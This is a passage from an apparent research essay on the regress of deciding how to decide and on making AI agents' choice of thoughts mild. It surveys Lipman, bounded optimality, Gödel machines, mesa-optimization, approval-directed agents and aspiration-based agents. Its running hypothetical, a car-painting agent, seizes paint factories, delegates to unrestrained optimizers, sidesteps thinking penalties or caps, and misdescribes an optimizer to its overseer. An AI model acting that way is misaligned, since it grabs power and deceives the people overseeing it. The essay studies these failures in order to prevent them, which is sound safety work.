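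Another problem is which action to evaluate. A robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1, and digging in the wrong place is worth 0.

| Site | Metal | Chance that it is there | Value if found | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |

With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because a copper test could no longer change its choice. Otherwise, it should test for copper. Three sites are easy to work through by hand, but with many sites, even choosing the first test is NP-hard. This remains true when the agent can test each action only once.

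Choosing a series of tests to identify a situation can be harder still. Suppose a robot at the edge of a gap must determine whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening. The best first test depends on how many tests will follow. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this problem PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as planning a winning strategy in a long game against chance.

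These results don't contradict the theorem about the rover, because the rover runs a single planning program and can't direct it. The pink-car agent faces the harder kind of choice, since it has to decide whether to think about body shops or paint factories. Conitzer and Sandholm say they aren't arguing against metareasoning, and their results concern the worst cases. The metalevel policies that Callaway and colleagues trained were close to optimal on small problems. Because choosing thoughts optimally can take so much computation, agents will in practice choose them by approximate methods, which need not be mild.

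### Hacking's reply to Savage

Hacking accepted that thinking about thinking has a cost but denied that the regress was a paradox. His example was a scientist who needs to calculate a quantity and can either compute it exactly or estimate it by running many random simulations. She may spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding which to do, and the computer may then run for hours. Hacking argued that practical estimates of cost are accurate only to within one or two percent, so the cost of the pencil work "gets rounded off". If the computer runs for ten hours, those ten minutes are less than 2 percent of the total.

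Icard gives a numerical version. The scientist has to tell the local authorities whether the roads will be icy so that they can decide whether to spread chemicals. A report of ice is worth 15 if right and −20 if wrong, and a report of no ice is worth 10 if right and −25 if wrong. She initially thinks ice is as likely as not. The exact method and the simulation each subtract 2.5 from her payoff. The exact method's answer is 90 percent reliable, but there is a 60 percent chance that it will never finish. The simulation's answer is 75 percent reliable. She can first find out whether the exact method will finish, which subtracts 1.

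| Strategy | Expected result after costs |
|---|---|
| Report ice immediately | −2.5 |
| Try the exact method | −0.4 |
| Run the simulation | 1.25 |
| Find out whether the exact method will finish, then choose | 2.35 |

(Icard's own figures for the last two are −1.125 and 0.825, because of slips in the arithmetic, but the last strategy is the best either way.)

So it can be worth thinking about how to think, as Hacking said. But in this example the scientist shouldn't round the effort of doing so down to zero. Finding out whether the exact method will finish would improve on the simulation by 2.1 if it took no effort, but the effort subtracts 1, nearly half of that gain. The scientist also has to work out the table before she knows that the last strategy is best. If that took effort worth more than 1.1, she would have done better to start the simulation without considering the alternatives.

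Icard makes a similar objection to Hacking. Metareasoning takes negligible effort in Hacking's story because there is only one level and it is easy, but nothing shows that this holds in general. That depends on whether later levels take less effort or more. Mongin notes that an endless series of stages can fit into a finite time if the stages shorten quickly enough. If the first level takes ten minutes and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes 20 minutes. In the analysis by Lin and colleagues, each level of optimal metareasoning takes more effort than the last, so even a short series soon becomes impractical. Hacking's reply therefore works for an agent whose higher-level choices are much simpler than its lower-level ones, such as a choice between two computer programs.

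Icard attributes Savage's worry about paradox to a mistake about how to use decision theory. Three claims can't all be true: that an agent can consult the theory before any choice, that consulting it is a form of deliberation, and that under the theory, it is sometimes best not to deliberate. A driver speeding toward a fork in the road, for example, should pick a branch immediately. Icard gives up the claim that an agent can always consult the theory. An observer can use the theory to show that the driver was right not to deliberate, even though the driver had no time to use it.

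### Lipman's fixed point

Economists often explain imperfect choices by assuming that a person picks the best way of deciding, given the effort each way takes. This seems inconsistent, since a person who can't find the best action presumably can't find the best way of deciding either. Lipman also asks whether a modeller describing the person from outside can make this assumption anyway.

In Lipman's example, an agent can take $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number and knows what a prime is, so logically it has all the information it needs, like Savage's bettor with the digit of π. Lipman represents the agent's ignorance by letting it treat both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible. The agent learns which answer to rule out by doing a computation.

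A model that contains only the $100 and the gamble omits the agent's option of trying to find out whether the number is prime. The modeller has to add that option, but the agent may have doubts about it, and may also have ways to resolve those doubts.

| Stage | Options added | Doubts about them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the $100, or take the gamble | Is the number prime? |
| 1 | Test the number on a calculator, then choose | Can the calculator handle 500 digits? How long will it take? |
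| 2 | Look for a better method in a book of algorithms, then decide whether to test | Does the book contain one? Is it worth the time to look? |
| 3 | Ask someone which book to buy, and so on | Does that person know? |

The modeller wants to reach a fixed point, a stage at which the options include every way of resolving the agent's doubts and the doubts include every uncertainty about the options. A further stage would add nothing. Lipman argues that the modeller can then assume the agent picks the option it perceives to be best, because the model already includes any doubt about the agent's ability to choose.

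The series may not reach a fixed point even after infinitely many stages. Suppose the modeller goes through stages 0, 1, 2 and so on forever and then pools all the options. One way to investigate the agent's doubts is to take a doubt from stage 0, then one from stage 1, then one from stage 2, without ever stopping. The pool doesn't contain this procedure, because it draws on every stage and so isn't an option at any single stage. The pool also leaves out some procedures that take only two steps. For example, a procedure could start with a computation that has infinitely many possible answers, and then investigate a doubt from stage n if the answer is n.

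Lipman's solution is to continue past the finite stages using the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first stage after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. He adds the missing procedures at stage ω + 1. Adding them raises new doubts, which lead to new procedures at later stages.

The series eventually ends because each procedure can draw on only so many stages. A procedure that uses doubts from stages 3, 8 and 40 is already an option at stage 41. A procedure is missing from a pool only if no stage in the series comes after all the stages it uses, as with the endless investigation and the finite stages. Lipman proves that there is an upper limit, though perhaps an infinite one, on how many stages any procedure can use. Some transfinite series are so long that any list of stages within that limit is followed by a later stage in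 the series. When the modeller pools the options from such a series, every possible procedure has already appeared at some earlier stage. The next stage adds no options and therefore no doubts, so this is the fixed point.

The proof needs a limit on how much a single computation can reveal. If an agent considers three situations possible, there are 2³ = 8 ways to assign yes or no to them, and any collection, even an infinite one, has more such assignments than members. If every assignment were a possible computation, new options would always outnumber the situations that describe the agent's doubts, and no fixed point could exist. Lipman therefore limits how many stages' doubts one computation can draw on, although the limit may be a very large infinite number.

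He also shows that the ordinary infinite series is enough if each computation has finitely many possible answers and draws on finitely many stages, and if there is a fixed maximum number of steps. An AI agent working to a deadline on a real computer would plausibly meet these stricter conditions, so the stages beyond ω matter more for the generality of the proof than for such an agent.

### What the fixed point leaves open

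Lipman's theorem shows that a modeller can consistently describe an agent that has limited reasoning ability and still picks what it perceives as the best option. The agent doesn't have to go through the series, so Lipman's reply is to deny premise 5. Later descriptions can obscure this. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021), for instance, presents the regress as a player's repeated choice between accepting the current result and computing again, and describes Lipman as investigating whether this sequence converges. In Lipman's own account, the modeller extends the series to find the right description of the agent.

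The theorem also gives no procedure for making decisions, since it proves that suitable options and doubts exist without showing how to construct them. It takes the agent's perceptions as given, though they may be completely wrong and may depend on how someone presents the problem. Lipman imagines a game with 45,000 strategies in which the second strategy on the list is always better than the first. A player will probably notice this and avoid the first. If someone moves the better strategy to row 20,000, the player may well choose the first, although the game is the same. Some doubt remains even at the fixed point, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

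Of the three conclusions that people draw from the regress, the result is most useful against the claim of impossibility. It removes the apparent contradiction in describing a limited agent as choosing optimally by its own judgment. It doesn't reduce the computation that optimal metareasoning requires, and it doesn't justify the agent's way of thinking in Lin's sense, since an agent with badly mistaken perceptions also fits the model.

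The theorem doesn't make the agent mild, either. At the fixed point, the car painter's options include investigating how to take over the paint factories, and the agent does this if it looks best. Lipman's proof doesn't depend on this maximizing. The series of options and doubts would reach the same fixed point if the agent accepted any option above a threshold, because the agent applies its choice rule only after the series has ended. Lipman separately rules out such an agent because he sees no explanation but whim for choosing one option while perceiving another as better. This is close to Byron's objection to opening the Shiraz. A designer who wants a mild agent has to reject Lipman's view of choice or give the agent a utility function under which the mild option looks best.

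## Ending the regress with a level that is not reasoned about

At some point, a real agent takes a step without first deciding to take it. A chess program follows its search rule because it is coded to, and a tired house hunter eventually stops looking. On this view, the regress ends there and premise 1 of the argument is false, because a choice can be rational even if the agent never chose the method used to make it. The difficulty is explaining why a step the agent doesn't reason about should be a good one. Perhaps a designer worked it out beforehand, the step is too simple to need reasoning, or the agent can revise it later.

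### Optimizing the program before it runs

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian move the optimizing from the agent to its designer. They object that an agent can choose the best computations for each decision only if its metalevel takes no time. They also find it hard to see how an agent that considers one decision at a time could justify an imperfect series of computations. They therefore ask which program a designer should install, given all the situations the agent may face. The designer controls the program, which produces both the computations and the actions.

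Let M be a machine, E a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility of running program l on M in those environments. The agent has bounded optimality if its program is

l\* = the program with the highest V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run

The definition needs no separate penalty for computation time, because a program that computes for too long on M acts too late and scores lower. Under this definition, the best program may contain a metalevel or simply follow a fixed routine.

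Some program always meets this standard. Russell and Subramanian imagine a computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing tournament chess against grandmasters. Its memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected result, although nobody knows which.

Their worked case is a mail-sorting machine that scans the address on each letter and must choose a bin before the next letter arrives. It can run several recognition programs in a row, and when time runs out it uses the answer from the most accurate one that has finished. The numbers in one of their examples fit this setting. A quick program takes 2 seconds and is right 20 percent of the time, a medium one takes 5 seconds and is right 50 percent, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and is right 70 percent. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within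 10 seconds.

| What the machine runs | Chance of sorting the letter correctly | Same, if the quick program were right 30 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The slow program is the most accurate, but it finishes in time for only 30 percent of letters. With the original numbers, the medium program does equally well with or without the quick one before it. If the quick program is slightly better, running both is best. The designer does this calculation once, and the machine then runs the same sequence on every letter without computing which programs to run.

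Russell and Subramanian give a method for finding the best sequence when the designer knows how arrival times vary. They tested it in a simulation with 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds. Accuracy rose from 59 percent after one second to 99 percent after five. At about six letters a minute, the rate at which the machine got the most done, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's performance also held up when arrival times became more erratic.

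The designer can also learn the recognition programs from experience. If each learned program is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of accuracy is within 0.01 of the truth, the finished sequence falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04, with high probability. This learning happens outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent that learns while it runs may have no stable best program and may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

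Even without learning, any small change in the machine can change which program is exactly optimal. Asymptotic bounded optimality is a looser property meant to avoid this problem. A program has it if there is some number k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program does at least as well on a machine k times as fast as any other program does on the original machine. The program may therefore waste speed, but only by a constant factor.

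Some programs have this property whatever form the time pressure takes. One runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. It can be compared with a program built for a deadline of t seconds. The first stage built for at least t seconds has a deadline shorter than 2t, so all the stages up to and including it take less than 4t in total. On a machine four times as fast, they finish before t.

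This program has no rule for when to stop if nothing interrupts it. Russell and Subramanian have the designer supply an "aspiration level", a quality of answer at which the program stops. The result is a satisficer at the metalevel, and its threshold comes from the designer's calculation rather than from a higher level inside the agent.

The computer scientist Sanmay Das endorses bounded optimality as a goal but raises two difficulties. The designer has to specify which problems the agent should expect, and it isn't obvious how. Even after the designer has specified them, finding the best program is usually intractable. The second difficulty brings the regress back for the designer, who also has limited time and must decide how long to search.

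Automated machine learning tools search for a good way to train a model on a given dataset. They do part of a designer's work and face the same difficulty. Hüllermeier and colleagues report that most of these tools alternate between generating a candidate method and testing it, under a time limit. One tool, ML-Plan, also reasons about when to stop exploring and re-examine its best candidates. Hüllermeier and colleagues have the impression that no existing tool does this in a provably optimal way.

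So bounded optimality ends the agent's regress by passing it to the designer. This helps if the designer has months to think and the agent has seconds, especially when the agent will use the result on millions of letters.

### A reflex that decides whether to think

A fixed sequence suits a mail sorter, but an agent that meets unfamiliar problems may need to think about how to think, sometimes at several levels. Icard sketches a design that allows this. Before every step, a monitor chooses whether to think or act. If it chooses to act, the agent does whatever it is currently disposed to do. If it chooses to think, the agent picks a question and answers it as well as it can, and then the monitor runs again. The question can be about the problem itself, which other options exist, or how to settle an earlier question, so the agent can reason at as many levels as it needs.

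The monitor responds without deliberation to a few easily detected cues, such as how much is at stake and how much time is left. The agent can still consider whether it ought to be thinking, but only after the monitor has allowed it to think, and the answer can at most affect what the monitor does next. Icard relies on a version of Hacking's reply that higher-level thinking uses negligible resources, but he needs this to be true only of the monitor.

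A small simulation supports part of this idea. Icard gave agents random decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 100. Before choosing, an agent could draw samples from its model of the world to estimate which action was best, but each sample lowered its payoff by an amount that varied from problem to problem. Most agents drew a fixed number of samples. One agent first checked the reduction per sample and then followed a simple rule, drawing 1 sample if the reduction was above 2.5 points, 15 if it was below 0.5, and an intermediate number for values in between.

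| Agent | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|
| Always 1 sample | 65.6 |
| Always 2 or always 3 samples | 67.4 |
| Always 5 samples | 65.9 |
| Always 9 samples | 61.1 |
| Checks the cost first | 68.5 |

Icard gave the last agent the same penalty for its check as for one extra sample. Without that penalty the agent averaged 70.6, so it would still have come out slightly ahead if every check had deducted 3 points.

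The simulation covers one check about one quantity. Icard leaves it to future work to test a monitor that lets an agent climb many levels. He also wrote the sampling rule knowing the range of costs, so the quality of this reflex came from a designer too.

The larger gap for mildness is that the monitor controls whether the agent thinks but not what it thinks about. Icard doesn't specify how the agent generates its questions or picks among them, though he suggests it could pick by the expected value of information. Even if the car painter's monitor worked purely by reflex, the car painter could choose the question with the highest expected value each time the monitor allowed another thought. That question might be how to take over the paint factories. A strict monitor would limit the number of such thoughts, much as Kinniment's penalty does, without making any of them milder.

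### When it is rational to stop

A mechanism that stops the regress doesn't show that stopping there is rational. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Hanti Lin argues, roughly, that an agent may stop once going up another level is no longer clearly better than taking one of the actions already available. The agent doesn't have to prove that stopping is best. The car painter that always considers five plans can keep doing so unless it has a clear reason to expect a gain from reconsidering that number.

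Lin connects this to adaptive rationality, the idea that a rule is rational if it suits the environment where the agent uses it. Whether five plans suit the painter's environment is a fact about that environment, so the painter can be rational without being able to show that it is. Some philosophers accept the same consequence in a similar debate about what people should do when they are unsure which moral principles are correct. They stop the regress of principles for handling that uncertainty by holding that at least one principle applies to people whatever they believe about it, even if they have good reason to reject it.

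Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, links the regress to another puzzle, that sensible ways of deciding can lead to actions that look irrational. For example, a conference-goer books the first hotel room under $150 that is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This method saves her a lot of effort, but it also leads her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one at the top of her price range.

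Many followers of Herbert Simon would call the booking rational because the method used to choose it was rational. Thorstad calls the method rational but the booking irrational. He judges actions, deliberation and thinking about deliberation separately, asking at each level whether the agent took the option with the highest expected utility. He counts the effort of comparing rooms when he judges the method, but not when he judges the booking.

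He supports this separation with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They may have been right not to check their first answer, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort, but the reasoning that produced the answer was still bad. A well-designed monitor will let some mistakes through, so a good last level doesn't guarantee that the levels below it perform well.

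Separating the levels also means that the agent doesn't have to solve all of them before it acts, because each level is a separate problem whose best answer may be to do nothing. Thorstad gives the example of twelfth-order deliberation, which would be too demanding and unreliable to be worth starting. He thinks people probably face only the first few levels, since they can't respond to reasons at the higher ones. People seem to manage their own thinking largely through feelings that arise while they think, such as doubt, and these feelings are much like the cues in Icard's monitor.

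Thorstad doesn't think satisficing can stop the regress by itself. The social theorist Jon Elster had proposed that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and take a satisfactory action. Thorstad replies that a satisficer needs a threshold, an order in which to consider its options and a way of adjusting the threshold, and that people often deliberate about all three. A designer who wants a satisficing metalevel for the car painter therefore has to fix each of these.

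Thorstad's account is more useful for judging an agent than for guiding it. If third-level thinking isn't worthwhile, the agent is right to skip it, but like the driver speeding toward a fork, it may be unable to work this out. A designer often can. Thorstad's separation of the levels also matters to designers because a mild rule for actions doesn't make the thinking mild, and a mild rule for thinking can still allow an extreme action. Thorstad himself thinks the agent should maximize at every level.

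### Programs that can rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical design in which no part of the program is permanently fixed. One part of the program deals with the outside world, and another searches for proofs about the program as a whole. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the program's own code. The machine rewrites its code only when it has proved that

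expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search for proofs

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find by waiting. One proof therefore settles both whether the change is good and whether to look for a better one first. The machine can rewrite its proof searcher by the same test, so it needs no separate level for improving the searcher.

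The machine still starts from axioms it hasn't examined. If one is false, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent set of axioms of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may miss real improvements. The first useful proof may also take impractically long to find.

A Gödel machine would not keep a mild rule for its own sake. Suppose the car painter is a Gödel machine whose utility is the probability of a pink car, and it starts by choosing actions with a quantilizer. If it proves that maximizing would do better, it discards the quantilizer. If its utility includes a penalty for thinking, it has a reason to keep stopping early, but it will also adopt any way around the penalty that it can prove worthwhile.

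Turing reinforcement learning, a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, keeps a small core of the agent fixed. The core learns from rewards and can run programs on a computer called the envelope. The agent can improve anything in the envelope. The core treats the envelope as part of its environment, though it starts out knowing more about the envelope than about the rest. It learns which programs are worth running the same way it learns which actions are worth taking, so metareasoning becomes a case of ordinary learning.

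Kosoy would justify the core with a regret bound, which is a proven limit on how far the agent's total reward can fall below that of the best strategy in some class. If the total shortfall grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the average shortfall per step would be ten times smaller at step 10,000 than at step 100. The agent learns whatever partial patterns the core can hold, then uses them and the envelope to find larger ones. It doesn't need a complete model of the world, which would never fit inside it.

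### The least examined rule

A pseudonymous blogger on AI has objected that an agent's last level is the part it has the least reason to trust. In the blogger's parable, an agent discovers a faster algorithm for making decisions. It then sets up a procedure for deciding when to look for faster algorithms, and another for improving that procedure. Several levels later, a dumb, fast predator eats the agent while it is still improving its procedures.

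Because its resources are limited, every agent has to stop reasoning about its own reasoning at some level, and the blogger calls the outermost rule the boundary. A company may review its projects, and even review how it does those reviews, but nobody reviews that second review. When an agent examines its outermost rule, it tends to find that the rule was poor, so it should suspect the new outermost rule too. Yet any justification it gives for how it spent its last second will eventually depend on that new rule.

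Some readers tried to remove the boundary. One suggested that after a few levels the rules for improving rules look much the same, so a single rule might improve both itself and the level below. That proposal has the same structure as the Gödel machine. Another imagined a robot that thinks for an hour, designs the best code it can and then runs it, so that every trade-off about further thinking becomes part of one design problem. But the robot does not examine the method it uses during that hour. A third noted that an algorithm can sometimes approximate the limit of an infinite series, but admitted that one could then ask whether a better approximation exists.

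Kosoy replied that the core is the boundary and that regret bounds justify it. This seems the best of the replies, because it accepts that the agent can't examine its own outermost rule and leaves that to someone else with far more time. But the justification extends only as far as the theorem, and a bound on lost reward doesn't show whether the reward leaves out the paint factories.

Another reply distinguished two kinds of boundary, using the Go program AlphaGo to illustrate them. Its "ceiling" is the fixed procedure that adjusts its neural networks during training. Its "floor" is the networks' instant judgment of a position, which all its longer calculations rely on. Changes to the floor are more dangerous than changes to the ceiling, because even small ones can alter everything that depends on it. The blogger was mainly concerned with ceilings but also saw a problem with fast judgments.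 An agent that makes ten of them a second and needs a minute to justify each one falls behind by 599 every minute. A useful theory would have to reduce to rules quick enough to guide such judgments as the agent makes them.

Fast judgments matter for mildness because they determine which plans an agent thinks of first. A rule to stop after five plans has little effect on the car painter if the paint factories come to mind first.

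### Who optimized the last level

A designer can give the car painter a fixed metalevel policy, such as "consider plans in the order a human painter would, and stop after five". The painter doesn't choose this policy, so it isn't maximizing at the metalevel. To that extent, its choice of thoughts can be mild without a regress. But the designer may have maximized when choosing the policy.

Suppose a developer writes 1,024 such policies, tests them all and installs the one whose plans score highest. Although none of the policies maximizes anything, if the installed painter uses a quantilizer with q = 0.1, its selection strength can reach 13.3 bits, the same as for the painter that chose among 1,024 plan generators. The calculation is the same whether the agent makes the selection as it runs or someone else makes it beforehand.

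Bounded optimality takes this to the extreme. Compared with picking a program at random, picking the best program for an 8-megabyte machine can involve up to 2^26 (about 67 million) bits of selection. Most of that selection is needed just to get a program that works at all, so the figure is a poor measure of danger. The utility function that the designer optimizes for matters more, and the program itself doesn't have to contain it. If that function leaves out the paint factories and the machine can take them over, the best program may well do so, even if it is a fixed routine that never compares two plans.

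The best program also changes with the hardware. On a machine twice as fast, running only the slow recognition program sorts 45.5 percent of letters correctly, and no other sequence does better. The quick and medium programs together, which tied for best on the original machine, sort 37.5 percent correctly. So a developer who optimizes again for each new machine can't assume that an earlier test of mildness still applies.

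Optimizing a policy in advance lets the developer inspect it before anyone uses it, and choose it because it resembles the way human painters think rather than because it scores well. Selection in advance can also reward only behavior that appears in the tests, whereas an agent that searches as it runs can find an extreme plan for a situation nobody foresaw. These advantages last only while the policy stays fixed, and an agent that can rewrite its code may replace a policy it can't justify.

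### Does training produce search?

In a neural network, training rather than a designer sets the last level. Training selects strongly for high scores, so some researchers worry that it will produce mesa-optimizers, networks that themselves search for high-scoring plans. The usual argument is that training favors simple programs, and a search procedure with a simple goal is a very compact way to produce complicated behavior. If this is right, a network that looks like a fixed rule could contain the strong optimization that the rule was supposed to exclude.

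*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that this confuses short programs with efficient ones. A program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order is very short but extremely slow. Human programmers like short programs because their time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network whose computing budget is already fixed. The post's example is a budget of 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If evaluating one plan took a thousandth of that budget, comparing 1,000 plans would use all of it. A network that used the same budget for learned rules of thumb might well do better.

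The post lists several exceptions. Training may still favor search in tasks with few regularities to learn, such as solving random mazes. Future training methods may also restrict how much information a network can store, which would favor short programs. Finally, the argument covers only search in the sense of evaluating many candidates, so training could still produce a network that steers toward a goal as a thermostat does, by responding to the gap between the current state and the desired one.

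John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed this definition in the comments. He defines search as any general method that takes a problem and returns a plan that solves it. Skilled people evaluate few complete solutions and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Wentworth counts this as search, but under the post's definition it is "not very search-like". Wentworth's definition is more relevant to mildness, because a car painter that finds the factory scheme by analogy, after considering three plans, has used little computation but is not mild.

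The fixed budget is also less of a constraint than it was in 2022. A language model that reasons in text runs its network again for each word or part of a word it writes. At 50 steps per run, 1,000 words of reasoning allow at least 50,000 steps in sequence. Even if no single run has room for much search, the argument doesn't rule out search spread over many runs.

Even where the argument holds, it doesn't show that a network's choices are mild. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, examines tens of thousands of positions before each move, and its developers train its network to imitate the results of that search. The network can then suggest a strong move without examining any further positions. A painter trained in the same way on a maximizer's plans could propose the factory scheme without any search.

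## Proposals for making the choice of thoughts mild

Training or a designer can build strong optimization into a rule that looks fixed, so anyone who wants an agent to think mildly needs a reason to trust the rule that chooses its thoughts. Several proposals could provide that reason, although they were mostly meant for actions. An overseer's approval could guide each step of thinking. Or the designer could put fixed limits on thinking, give the agent a target to hit instead of a quantity to maximize, or ration the total amount of selection.

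Each proposal has to pass three tests. It must end the regress without leaving a maximizer at the top. It must keep working when the agent can pass work to other optimizers, such as a successor or rented software. It must also let the agent finish its task, in this case getting the car painted.

### Approval for each thought

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an AI system, Arthur, that works for a person, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur acts on these predictions, so Hugh doesn't have to rate every action himself. If Arthur predicts that Hugh would object to taking over the paint factories, it leaves them alone, however much a takeover would raise the chance of a pink car.

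But predicting Hugh's ratings takes thought, and Arthur could do that thinking by the usual maximizing, running whichever calculation most improves the prediction. Christiano proposes applying the same rule inside the agent, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. With a chess program, for example, Hugh could rate the choice of which lines to explore instead of the move.

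Christiano compares two versions of this idea in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. In the first, every internal decision serves the rating of the final action, so Arthur thinks about paint factories whenever that might lead to an action Hugh would like. In the second, each internal decision has its own rating, so Arthur does so only if Hugh would approve of the thought. Christiano prefers separate ratings where they are feasible, but he sees little danger in the first version, since a harmful action would still get a low rating. This reasoning holds if Hugh's ratings are reliable. If they aren't, a metalevel that searches for highly rated actions will also find the ones he misjudges, so only separate ratings make the thinking itself milder.

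A computer cannot check every step for Hugh's approval, because working out whether he would approve of moving a number from one memory location to another itself requires moving numbers in memory. Christiano accepts that at this level the program just executes its next instruction, as a goal-directed program does. The regress therefore ends much as it does with a reflex stopping rule, and the unchecked steps need to be too simple to contain a search. People can verify this in code they wrote, but not easily in a neural network. Christiano thinks the most important question for later work is probably whether developers can build an intelligent agent of this kind without introducing goal-directed behavior inside it.

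One reader objected that internal approval only moves the errors in Hugh's ratings down a level. Christiano's post contains a partial answer, which is that Arthur would have to look for Hugh's errors to exploit them, and Hugh wouldn't approve of looking. But the objection is right that errors don't become rarer, and Arthur could still come across them by accident. Suppose Hugh mistakenly gives a top rating to one thought in 1,000. If Arthur compares ten possible thoughts at each of 100 steps, it uses 1,000 ratings and is as likely to meet such a mistake as an agent that compares 1,000 whole plans with the same error rate.

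Misjudging one thought may do less damage than misjudging a whole plan, because the agent still needs approval for its next thought, whereas it would carry out the plan. If reaching the factory scheme took five thoughts that Hugh should reject, and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past him, all five would do so once in 10^15 attempts. But the chances may not be independent. If Hugh accepts the first thought because he doesn't understand the paint industry, he will probably accept the other four for the same reason.

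Approval works better for delegation than a satisficer's threshold does, because Hugh can give a low rating to a plan to build a maximizer, even though the plan meets the threshold. As Christiano puts it, the agent inherits its reflective stability or instability from the overseer. This protection fails if Hugh doesn't recognize what he is rating, for example if Arthur describes a powerful optimizer as scheduling software.

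The agent's usefulness also depends on Hugh. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the result. Christiano would give Hugh powerful computers, assistants and plenty of time. He also argues that Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows. If a diamond is in one of two boxes, Hugh can rate Arthur's choice of box by where the diamond probably is, without finding out where it is.

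Christiano planned to build these agents by iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a family of methods in which AI assistants help an overseer to supervise more capable systems. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, doubts that IDA would ever work well but tries to keep the idea of approval without it. He sees two problems. First, a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, so no human could rate an AI system's thoughts one by one. The system needs a learned stand-in for Hugh, and its judgments may differ from his. Second, the stand-in has to rate ideas that the real Hugh wouldn't understand, such as a novel physical effect in a design for nanotechnology.

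Byrnes now argues that human pride already works this way. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest. He could win Hugh's praise by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, which makes the plan unattractive before he does anything. This is a real case of approval affecting a thought in a capable mind without a supervisor who reads every thought.

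How far it helps is much less clear. Byrnes concedes that Alex may go ahead if other motives outweigh his pride. A reader pointed out that nothing corrects the imagined Hugh if his approval drifts from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was looking for mechanisms to study and had no plan for alignment. He says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to safe AI.

### Caps and fixed algorithms

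A designer can avoid relying on anyone's judgment by capping the agent's computing. Suppose the hardware stops the car painter after 30 computations, and the painter then has to act on what it has found. The agent no longer needs to reason about how long to think, which ends that part of the regress. Unlike a penalty on thinking, a cap also prevents the agent from running a 31st computation when the stakes are higher.

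Capping the painter at 30 computations doesn't restrict what those computations are about. If each one evaluates a random plan from the base distribution, and the painter keeps the best, no plan becomes more than 30 times as likely as before, which is a selection strength of at most 4.9 bits. But suppose the painter uses each computation to find which half of the remaining plans contains the best one. Thirty computations then narrow about a billion plans down to one, a selection strength of 30 bits.

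A cap on the agent's own computing also can't stop it from delegating, since starting a program on a rented server may take only one computation. If the cap covered everything the agent sets in motion, the designer would have to decide whose thinking counts, as with Kinniment's penalty. The cap has to suit the task as well. If it is too low, the agent can't solve problems where thinking helps only after many steps, but raising it for those problems gives the agent more room to search on easy ones.

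Arbital's stricter condition allows only known algorithms that never maximize, and almost no outside computing. It covers how a system directs its thinking as well as how much it thinks. No level of the system can contain a maximizer, and the limit on outside computing also addresses delegation.

The painter couldn't ask a navigation app for the fastest route to the body shop, because finding the fastest route is a maximization. It couldn't use an ordinary neural network, because nobody knows exactly which algorithms training has produced inside one. It also couldn't use a better method it had invented unless someone first checked that the method didn't maximize.

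A looser condition would need some way to measure how much optimization is too much. Arbital gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps part of the world at one temperature. Putting one in the drying room adds a little optimization to the painter's surroundings, but that is hardly the same as building a second agent. Arbital suggests including any optimization the agent delegates, so that building a helper could be mild only if the helper were just as mild.

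### Aiming for a target

SatisfIA, a volunteer research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, also proposes writing the agent's decision algorithm by hand, so that it can't emerge from training. But the algorithm is allowed to plan. The agent gets a target, called an aspiration, instead of a quantity to maximize. In the simplest version, it has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number. Unlike a satisficer, it does not accept a higher total.

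The project's example is an agent that fetches apples from a market. It can walk, which always works, or take public transport, which arrives before closing time two times in three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest average number of apples each choice could lead to.

| Choice | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
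| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
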